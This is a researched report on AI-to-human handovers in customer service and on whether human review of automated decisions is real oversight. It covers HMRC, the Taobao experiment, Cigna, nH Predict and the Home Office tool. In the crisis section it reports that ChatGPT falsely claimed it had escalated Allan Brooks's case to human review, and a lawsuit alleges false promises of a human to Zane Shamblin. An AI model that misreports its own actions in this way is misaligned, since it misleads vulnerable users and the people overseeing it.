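HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) has been trying for years to move simple questions online so that its advisers can help people who need more support. Older figures in *Customer service* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, look a lot like the automation trap. Between 2019–20 and 2022–23, the average time to handle a call rose by 21%, from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds, while advisers spent 6% fewer hours on calls. Together these figures imply that advisers answered about 22% fewer calls, a drop nearly four times as large as the drop in hours.

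The easy questions may have moved online, leaving advisers with the harder ones, or newer staff may have worked more slowly. Whatever the reason, a manager who cut staff in proportion to the fall in calls would have cut far too many. Over the same period, the time callers spent waiting for an adviser more than doubled, from 3.2 million hours a year to 7 million. The National Audit Office's *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service* found that digital services had not eased the pressure as much as HMRC expected.

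Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was harsher in January 2025, reporting that HMRC had answered 66.4% of attempts to speak to an adviser, with average waits of over 23 minutes, according to Wired-Gov's *HMRC accused of deliberately poor service and damage to public confidence* (2025). Portfolio Adviser's *‘Damning’ report says HMRC has damaged trust in the tax system* reports that HMRC also cut people off after 70 minutes on hold without explaining why or offering a callback. Disconnecting callers shortens the queue and lowers the average wait, because no answered call can have waited longer than 70 minutes.

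The committee said it was concerned that HMRC had degraded its phone service to drive people to its website. Civil Service World reported that HMRC's head at the time, Jim Harra, called the claims about its customer service "completely baseless" and said that waits had fallen by 17 minutes since the previous April. Falling waits make it harder to believe that HMRC was still trying to drive callers away, though they don't disprove the committee's suspicion about earlier years.

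HMRC's published waiting times also leave out the time callers spend listening to automated messages. Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament in February 2026 that the average speed of answer is measured from the moment a caller has finished listening to those messages. Somebody who hangs up during them has no recorded wait. The measure helps a manager judge whether there are enough advisers, but it understates how long callers spend on the phone before reaching one.

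Service has since improved. In September 2025 HMRC director Jonathan Athow told MPs that it was answering about 83% of calls, which still left perhaps three or four million unanswered, according to Sopher + Co's *Four million calls to HMRC unanswered every year, MPs told* (2025). Tax Adviser's *HMRC data shows mixed results* (2026) reported that HMRC met its 85% target over the full year 2025–26, for the first time. ICAEW's *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026) adds that HMRC missed its other five headline targets, and that a survey of taxpayers and their agents still found service quality below the expected standard.

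Satisfaction can be poor even when access improves because the 85% measures whether calls reach an adviser, whether or not the adviser solves the problem. HMRC estimated that 72% of its calls in 2023–24 were *failure demand*, calls made because something has gone wrong or is taking too long. A taxpayer who gets through, receives no solution and gets through again the next week adds two answered calls to the total.

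## What happens when a person takes over

Most published statistics on phone and chat service cover only what happens before an employee answers. Whether the customer then gets any help depends on how the conversation went before the employee joined, how much of it the employee can see, and what the employee is allowed to do. The best evidence comes from Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's online marketplace, where human workers stood by to take over chats from an AI system.

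### What sets off a handover

A user can trigger a handover by asking for a person. Otherwise, software or a human supervisor has to notice trouble.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba uses software to detect when its AI needs a human to step in. A language model identifies the customer's problem, asks follow-up questions and applies a standard solution. A separate program tracks what the customer wants and calls in a worker if the conversation moves to something the AI can't handle. This should help a customer who starts with a payment question and moves on to a damaged parcel. It seems less suited to catching a wrong answer to the payment question, because the topic hasn't changed.

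A second program checks for distress, meaning wording that suggests frustration or doubt about the service. Somebody has to decide how much frustration should trigger a transfer to a worker. A low threshold sends workers many customers who are merely brusque, while a high one delays the transfer until customers are already angry. A polite customer who quietly gives up may never trigger a transfer.

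A human supervisor can also step in on their own judgement before either program reacts. This takes attention, and the workers in Alibaba's study had about three chats open at a time.

### The Taobao experiment

Alibaba ran the experiment from 15 to 31 August 2024 with 647 customer service workers, who were remote freelancers paid per chat. It randomly gave 302 of them the AI system, while the other 345 kept handling every chat themselves. The study covers 680,676 chats and uses the first two weeks of August as a baseline.

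The AI could take only standard questions, which made up 5.8% of the chats. Workers who had the system supervised it as it answered these chats, and they handled all the others as before.

Across all chats, the system reduced the time spent by about 3%. It had no significant effect on ratings or on whether customers came back about the same issue within seven days. Within that average, eligible chats became about 15% shorter and their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, while ratings rose by 0.09 points in chats the AI never touched. In those untouched chats, workers with the system switched away from the customer less often, presumably because the AI was dealing with some of their other customers. Similarly, *Customer Service Operations* had found in theory that a firm that adds a chatbot may do best to keep its staff and have them give better service.

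To compare different kinds of handover, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 chats that the AI handled with similar chats that workers without the system handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover: software detected a problem beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
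| Emotional handover: software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 50% longer | up 6.0 points | down 0.93 |
| A worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | down 0.52 |
| No handover | 35.0% | 48% shorter | no clear change | down 0.86 |

Emotional handovers took about 50% longer. The paper gives the increase as 40.8%, but that is the coefficient from a regression on the logarithm of duration, and e^0.408 is about 1.50. The table and the 15% above also use converted figures.

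After a technical handover, customers were about as satisfied as those helped by a human from the start, and they were no more likely to come back. However, their chats took 21% longer, which is about a minute and a half on an average chat of 462 seconds.

Emotional handovers went worse on every measure, but the ratings are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because they fell almost as far in chats that no human joined. When each fall is weighted by its share of chats, those chats account for about two thirds of the total loss in ratings, and emotional handovers for less than a fifth. Customers in the chats without a human were no more likely to need a second contact, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked the way the AI communicated. Communication style does not as easily explain the rise in repeat contacts after emotional handovers.

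Stepping in early seems to have helped, but the ratings are again inconclusive. They fell 0.40 points less after a worker stepped in than after an emotional handover, with a standard error of roughly 0.26, so the difference could be due to chance. The gap in repeat contacts, 9.2 percentage points, is too large to be due to chance. However, workers chose which chats to enter and may have picked the ones they thought they could fix.

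### Why frustrated customers were harder to help

Workers did somewhat less after an emotional handover, sending 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. Wang and colleagues had a language model score what the workers wrote, and human checkers agreed with its scores in more than 85% of cases. Workers took the initiative, for example by explaining something unprompted, in 44% of emotional handovers and about 57% of other handovers. After emotional handovers, they also asked fewer useful questions and their solutions were less specific, but they were about as empathetic as in other handovers.

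The researchers attribute this to learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying once effort seems pointless. Pay may also have played a part. For ordinary chats, Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay by a quality bonus, but the paper describes pay for eligible chats as depending on volume alone. A worker paid per chat has little reason to spend extra time on a customer who will probably give a low rating anyway. But workers were paid the same way for technical handovers, where their effort didn't drop, so pay can't be the whole explanation.

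Emotional handovers also came late in the chat. Judging by the averages, customers had been through six or seven exchanges with the AI by then, compared with three or four before a technical handover or a worker's own decision to step in. Workers contributed 43% of all exchanges in emotional handovers and 65% in technical ones. Joining later explains part of this gap, so not all of it reflects lower effort.

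The researchers randomly assigned the AI system to workers, but they didn't randomize which chats escalated or when, so the experiment can't show how much damage the delay did. They matched chats on the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, the type of issue, the customer's history and the worker's record. But every customer in the emotional group became frustrated, while the matched chats only began in a similar way. Some of those frustrated customers would have lost patience with a human too, so the comparison probably makes emotional handovers look worse than they were. The 48% saving in chats without a handover is probably too high, because those are the chats that went smoothly. The results for eligible chats as a whole don't have this problem, because they come directly from the random assignment.

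The effect on ratings in emotional chats is also based on only 446 rated chats, and the AI system is more than two years old. A current model would probably encounter fewer requests it can't handle, but whether it would transfer an angry customer to a person sooner depends largely on the threshold the deployer sets. Alibaba could measure how much harm delay does by varying that threshold at random.

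The deployer could also have some workers do nothing but supervise, since they might notice frustration sooner. Wang and colleagues point out that these workers would spend all day with people the AI had just failed to help, and might lose touch with ordinary cases. Other customers would probably also lose the better service they had received.

### Passing on the case

In customer service, a *warm transfer* means the first agent stays on the line, introduces the customer to the next person and explains the problem. In a *cold transfer*, the agent puts the customer in a queue and disconnects, so the customer has to explain everything again.

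Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, in *Operational Strategies for Customer Service*, asked 202 people about cold and warm transfers. About 90% had experienced a cold transfer and 69% a warm one. Their average satisfaction was 2.53 out of 5 for cold transfers and 3.80 for warm ones. People who had never experienced one kind guessed how satisfied they would be with it. The warm transfer was preferred by 72%, even though the researchers had told them it might mean a longer wait. The survey described a phone call passing between two human employees, so it doesn't show how much context matters when a chatbot hands a customer to a person. Context probably matters at least as much to somebody who has just typed out the whole problem for a machine.

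Cold transfers are still the more common kind, and the researchers' model of a support desk suggests why. A warm transfer saves the specialist time, because the agent has already explained the case, but it ties up the agent until a specialist is free. On a line where another caller is always waiting, the firm saves money with a cold transfer if

R × (H + W) > S

R is what the agent earns for the firm per minute, H is the number of minutes it takes to explain the case, W is the expected wait for a specialist, and S is the value of the specialist's time that a warm transfer saves.

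Suppose R is $1, H is 2 minutes and S is $5. If a specialist is free, a warm transfer costs the firm $2 and saves it $5. If the agent first has to wait an average of 6 minutes, the transfer costs $8, so the firm spends less by putting the customer in the queue. Customers are therefore most likely to have to repeat themselves when the lines are busy and they have already waited longest.

The formula does not include the customer's time. The firm earns the same revenue from a request however it transfers the customer. In the full model, customers can avoid a channel where they are treated badly, but that helps only if they know about the bad treatment in advance and have another channel to use.

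This calculation doesn't apply to a chatbot, which could wait with the customer for an hour at almost no cost. But *Customer Service Operations*, drawing on research from 2023, describes chatbots as typically unable to make warm transfers, so customers often have to start again with a human. A language model can now summarise a conversation in seconds. Where customers still have to start again, the more likely causes are a second identity check or software that doesn't connect the chat to the phone system.

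A summary can also pass on the AI's mistake. In an example chat from Wang and colleagues, a customer had paid 653 yuan for a product but was refunded only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue with it. If the same AI had summarized the case faithfully, the next person would have read that the matter was settled, when the customer needed someone to check the order itself.

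### What the person who answers can do

In that example, the worker who took over checked the order, found a service fee the customer had left out of the refund claim, and returned the rest of the money. The worker could do this only because Alibaba had given them access to the order and the power to issue a refund.

An employee who has only the information or only the authority to act can do much less. Chadd Player said the Apple supervisor he reached could see the problem but not fix it. An employee who can give refunds but cannot see the purchase record can either take the customer's word for it, which invites false claims, or make the customer send the receipt again.

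Dada and colleagues assume in their model that the specialist resolves every request that reaches them. This is reasonable for studying when to transfer a customer, but the results apply only to deployers whose specialists can resolve the requests they receive.

Human employees also work under rules. Alibaba's workers and its AI both followed standard procedures, which were decision trees for handling common problems. A human can interpret such a procedure more flexibly or notice that the customer is on the wrong branch. But if no branch allows a refund, the human will still refuse it, though with more understanding. Even on Taobao, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week, and humans had handled almost all of those chats from start to finish. Some of those customers may just have wanted an update, but others had reached a person who could not solve their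 problem.

A deployer can deal with some of this by matching the authority of the person who takes over to the reason for the handover. If the software hands over a chat because the customer disputes a charge, it makes sense to send it to someone who can reverse charges. Sending it to a general queue adds another transfer, and by then the customer may be as frustrated as those in Alibaba's emotional handovers. In the Dukes and Zhu model, a first human with little authority saves the deployer money on refunds, which explains why some deployers would rather not match authority this way.

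### When the user is in crisis

People also tell chatbots that they want to die, including general chatbots such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. These products usually have no trained counsellor available to join the chat. The chatbot can name a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, but the user has to contact it themselves and, as in a cold transfer, start from the beginning.

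In at least one confirmed case, a chatbot said it had involved humans when it hadn't. During a conversation in 2025 that lasted about three weeks and ran to more than a million words, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. When he began to realise that this was false, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI, and later that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the chats. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler found these claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to escalate conversations since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

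Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's human support staff himself, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the chats. According to Adler, staff sent mostly generic or irrelevant replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the team responsible for safety.

A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges a false handover with far higher stakes. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. In The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), his parents allege that in an earlier conversation ChatGPT told him it was letting a human take over, "someone trained to support you through moments like this". When he asked whether it could do that, it allegedly replied that it couldn't and that the message appeared automatically. They allege that on the night he died ChatGPT promised him a human five more times, mentioned the 988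 crisis line in only one of those messages, and alerted nobody. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family, says on its page *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that the case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California state court.

It isn't clear where the alleged message came from. A separate safety program could have inserted it, or the model could have made it up. ChatGPT's remark that the message was automatic is weak evidence, because a language model is an unreliable source on how its own product works, as Brooks's case shows. The remedy depends on the source, but either way, a user who believes that a trained person is about to join may wait for them and not call anyone else. Users who are told that the chatbot can't bring in a human at least don't have that reason to wait.

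OpenAI told Fortune in October 2025 that the Brooks conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The changes it listed were pointing people towards professional help, tighter safeguards around sensitive subjects, and prompts to take a break when a session runs long. These changes affect the chatbot's behavior but don't bring a human into the conversation. OpenAI gave no figures in the statement on how many users reach the help they are directed to.

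The length of a conversation can also affect whether a chatbot names a crisis line. Nolan reported that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards can weaken in long chats. In the Shamblin complaint, the plaintiffs read OpenAI's documentation as showing that GPT-4o, the model Shamblin used, got a perfect score on self-harm instructions in tests that consisted of one harmful request and one answer. OpenAI tested GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, on conversations with several turns, which are closer to how a person in distress uses a chatbot. Both kinds of test measure only what the model writes. To find out whether a referral works, a tester would also have to check that the number connects from the user's country and that somebody answers.

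Crisis lines have limited staff, and the chatbot company doesn't set staffing levels. Suppose a line can answer 900 contacts a week and receives 1,000, so 90% of people get through. If chatbots send it another 300, only 69% get through. The company could count 300 successful referrals that week, even though the line helped no more people than before and some who would otherwise have got through did not. A company that relies on crisis lines as its human fallback should therefore know their answer rates and arguably help fund the lines.

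### Why companies don't simply bring in a human

Monitoring private conversations for signs of crisis would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are in danger, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people who are in danger and 9,990 who are not, so only about one in twelve alerts would be real. Human reviewers would have to read nearly 11,000 conversations, many of them intimate. An unnecessary police visit can also do harm, and users who know that strangers may read their chats might stop mentioning suicide.

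This is a good argument against sending every alert straight to the police, but a weaker one against having trained staff whom a user can choose to talk to. A user who accepts that offer has consented and is much less likely to be a false alarm. The company would still need enough staff to talk to everyone who accepts.

The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents plaintiffs including the Shamblins, alleges that OpenAI had the technical ability to flag dangerous messages for human review but chose not to use it. Adler made a narrower criticism of the Brooks case, that OpenAI had software that could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks but had not connected its signal to the rest of the safety process. More families have sued since. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reported a Canadian mother's case in June, and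 Tech Justice Law announced three further lawsuits in October.

In another case, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe says the company deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day, including chats that named people he was targeting. She accuses OpenAI of failing to warn any of them or to suspend his access. If she is right, the software flagged the account and people reviewed it within a day, but they failed to act properly on what they saw.

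## Whether human review of AI decisions is real oversight

Some people never try to reach a human because the deployer tells them one has already looked at their case. For example, an insurer's software flags a claim, a doctor on the insurer's staff signs the denial, and the patient gets a letter with the doctor's name on it. The insurer has a human in the loop, but the patient can't tell from the letter whether the doctor read the file or just clicked a button.

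### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to look at the case and information beyond the AI's output. Someone who sees only the data the system used can check its reasoning, but won't notice if the data belong to a different patient. Reviewers also need to be competent in the subject, know how the system tends to go wrong, and have the authority to change the result. Disagreeing with the system must not put them at any disadvantage.

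A human review can fail if the reviewer lacks even one of the things it requires, such as time or the power to change the decision. A specialist with the whole file and full authority can do very little in two seconds, and a clerk with an hour to spare can't change the decision if the software doesn't allow a different answer.

Managers can penalise reviewers for disagreeing with an AI system without telling them to agree. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to approve the AI's decision and ten minutes to overturn it, because overturning requires a written explanation. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer who approves everything closes 480 cases, while one who overturns 10% averages 1.9 minutes per case and closes about 250. If the employer ranks staff by cases closed, the second reviewer scores about half as high as the first.

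### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, reviewed certain claims. An algorithm called PXDX compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular diagnoses. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for denial. According to former employees, the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

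Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the denials would have taken 25,000 hours, which is about 70 doctors working full time for those two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled.

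The doctors who worked with PXDX had the same role as anyone who approves an AI system's output, although PXDX was a list of rules more than a decade old and involved nothing like a modern AI model.

Proper review would have eliminated some of the savings. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If the executives' figure is right, reviewing those claims properly would have cost more than denying them saved.

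Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, that it is incorrect to say doctors reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews take place after treatment and so never deny anyone care. A spokesperson repeated the objection in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, an article in the trade publication Becker's. Policyholders have since sued the company, but their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) takes the 1.2-second figure from ProPublica's article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

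Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, defended it more openly. He said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that making doctors review each one would add administrative cost. But the doctors are there to catch claims that shouldn't be denied. They have to read the files to do that, even if the list is medically sound and they would agree with it most of the time.

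Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified. The second doctor's letter cited van Terheyden's records, so that doctor probably spent more than 1.2 seconds on the review but still made the wrong decision.

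### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth is defending a lawsuit that alleges it used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. The company is the largest insurer in Medicare Advantage, a set of private plans that the US government pays to cover people who are over 65 or disabled. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving hospital.

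Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims, but Judge John Tunheim allowed the contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The company says that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions and that the case therefore rests on a "faulty premise."

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, left that question for later but gave the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence that could answer it. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgement and on what its internal AI Review Board discussed. It must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about care, but it does not have to disclose the source code.

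The records on pay and discipline may be the most informative. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth managers had set employees a goal of keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. An employee with that goal would have a good reason not to disagree with the program, even with the time, training and formal authority to do so.

The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but stricter criteria applied by humans could have caused it too. In August 2026 the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), and the court had not ruled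 on who made the decisions.

### What appeals reveal about the other denials

The original 2023 complaint presented the share of appealed denials that were reversed (90%) as nH Predict's error rate, and many news reports repeated the figure. The complaint also estimated that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nothing would be known about the other 99,800. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%.

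Newer figures narrow the range only slightly. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's watchdog, HHS OIG, examines how 19 insurers handled *prior authorization* (approval before treatment) in June 2024 for stays in skilled nursing facilities. A companion report covered two kinds of care that cost more. The health policy organisation KFF summarised both reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column below is the product of the two before it.

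| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Of every 100 nursing facility denials, patients or their doctors appealed 18, and insurers reversed about 17 of those. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if the 82 unappealed denials were all correct, to about 99%, if they were all wrong.

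The success rates in the table differ greatly, but the shares in the last column are similar. One possible reason is that people appeal a nursing facility denial only when their case is very strong. Insurers may also give in more easily on a nursing facility stay, which costs traditional Medicare about $16,000 on average, than on a $43,000 stay in a long-term care hospital.

The people who appeal aren't a random sample, so their appeals could make denials look either less or more sound than they are. If people appeal because they have the strongest cases, the remaining denials are sounder than the appeals suggest. But patients whose valid claims aren't obvious from the file may often give up, like the applicants in Deshpande and Li's study of office closures.

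A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. The original request may have lacked a document that the doctor sent later. KFF points out that if an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. It may be safer for the insurer to reverse a few denials early, even if it still thinks they were correct.

Finding the error rate for all denials requires checking the files for a random sample of them. HHS OIG did this for 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019, in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. It estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization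 Determinations in 2024* (2026). Using the appeal figure as the error rate for all denials would have overestimated that rate at least sixfold.

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. If 13% of denials were still wrong that year, insurers wrongly denied more than half a million requests. Patients appealed 11.5% of the denials and won 80.7% of the appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of appeals succeeded in 2025, but that figure covers only standard requests at six large insurers, so it doesn't show that the success rate has fallen.

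naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests in the 2026 report and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker’s, in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These figures concern admission to a facility, while nH Predict estimates how long patients will need care, so they say little about the program itself.

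Insurers' groups responded to the two reports through the trade site Fierce Healthcare. The Better Medicare Alliance said insurers had since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations. The industry association AHIP said the reports ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of this kind of care. Both may be right, but neither explains why insurers reversed 95% of the nursing facility denials they were asked to reconsider.

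### When disagreeing takes more work

A UK government tool shows how software can make a reviewer's job harder. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should consider doing next in a migrant's case. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about IPIC and published its findings in *Automating the hostile environment* in October 2024.

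According to Privacy International, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. An official who is unsure and has a backlog can save time by accepting, but then has less time to correct a mistake.

Asking officials to explain why they reject a recommendation could help the Home Office find faults in the tool, and it discourages them from rejecting recommendations on a whim. But a mistaken acceptance can harm a migrant at least as much as a mistaken rejection can harm the Home Office. The Home Office could ask for a short reason for both acceptances and rejections, or for a random sample of each, so that the tool no longer favours one answer.

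The Home Office's defence, recorded in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator, is that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the ministry sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them and encourages staff to reject any that are inappropriate. After accepting a recommendation, an official still has to enter the action in another system for it to happen. If this account is accurate, the lack of targets removes one penalty for disagreeing and the second system gives officials another chance to reconsider, but rejecting a recommendation still takes extra work.

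The regulator accepted this account in a dispute over how much of the documents the Home Office could withhold, without testing how carefully officials review recommendations. In August 2025 Privacy International raised that question with the regulator. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that the human review is inadequate and that some of the decisions may in effect be fully automated.

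### Reading an override rate

A low override rate alone doesn't support a deployer's claim that its AI is accurate or a critic's claim that the reviewers approve everything. The invented figures below are for 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, where changing a correct decision always makes it wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong AI decisions | Corrected | Correct ones spoiled | Override rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
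|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 400 |
| Careful | 400 | 300 | 100 | 4% | 200 |
| Changes 4% at random | 400 | 16 | 384 | 4% | 768 |
| Careful, with a better AI | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 |

Reviewers who almost never override the AI can leave 400 wrong decisions or 20. Reviewers who override 4% of decisions can halve the number of errors or nearly double it. A regulator that required a minimum override rate could therefore make things worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing decisions at random.

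A low override rate shows that reviewers are missing errors when the AI's error rate is known from another source to be much higher. If an independent sample shows that 4% of the AI's decisions are wrong and reviewers change only 0.1% of decisions, they have corrected at most one in 40 errors. If a deployer assigns cases at random and one reviewer changes 6% of them while a colleague changes none, at least one of the two is getting cases wrong. An auditor can also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

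### Experiments on reviewers

In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human oversight stops an AI from discriminating. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. Some got advice from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow the advice of either AI. The researchers also held interviews and workshops with participants.

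In an earlier account of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". In that case, their own preferences were a bigger problem than deference to the AI. The advice still had some effect, since the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Having a human make the final decision didn't filter out the discrimination.

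Discrimination is also hard to see one case at a time. Suppose an AI compares 100 pairs of equally qualified candidates, with one man and one woman in each pair, and recommends the man in 70 of them. Each of those recommendations looks defensible because the man is qualified. Even a careful recruiter who handles five of the pairs cannot see the pattern. Somebody has to count across all the decisions, which is a separate job from reviewing each one.

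*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people who supervised an AI while it worked. The agents carried out tasks on websites that contained 16 types of dark pattern. In one example, an agent using GPT-4o agreed to personalised advertising while subscribing to a content creator, because a misleading question made consent look necessary. The agents often missed such tricks, and they tended to put finishing the task first even when they noticed one.

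The human supervisors could watch the agent, stop it and take over at any time. This helped the agents avoid more of the dark patterns, but not all of them. Supervising took mental effort, and people's attention narrowed as they watched. They had full authority and could see everything on the screen, but they lacked sufficient attention, which a deployer can't supply by adding more controls. The agents were early 2025 models, and newer ones may detect more of the dark patterns on their own.

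The effect of adding a human reviewer also depends on whether the human or the AI is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better where humans outperformed the AI and worse where the AI outperformed humans. As models improve, reviewers will more often be worse at the task than the AI. A deployer may then benefit more from a reviewer who handles only the cases where a human knows something the system doesn't, such as what a patient said on the phone.

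### Green, Elish and their critics

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He concluded that the policies therefore do harm. They make it look acceptable to use a flawed algorithm, because a human will supposedly catch its mistakes, and they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

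One can accept the first step of Green's argument and reject the second. If poor review is merely ineffective, it costs some salaries and may still catch the occasional error. Green's conclusion depends on whether the deployer could have used the system without the reviewer. Cigna probably couldn't have used its system in the same way, because insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the doctors' signatures made the mass denials possible. A social network would probably run its spam filter with or without a reviewer, so weak review does less damage there.

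Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how human reviewers and operators can be blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

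The Cigna doctors partly fit this description. The company built the list and the batch approvals, but the denial letters carried the doctors' names, and the press published several of those names. The doctors still deserve some of the blame because, unlike the pilots, they had months or years to object, and nobody forced them to sign tens of thousands of denials without reading the files.

Other researchers think oversight can work if it is designed well. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that overseers need enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, control over their own behaviour and suitable intentions. On this view, the failures Green collected show that particular arrangements lacked one of these conditions. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023),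 recommends assuming that overseers may be incompetent or self-interested and building in checks, such as making them justify their decisions and having more than one person decide.

Green's remedy is similar to this. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that using one is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit its case to public review. The disagreement is over whether the agency can go ahead without that evidence. Green would not allow it, while a policy that only requires a human in the loop would.

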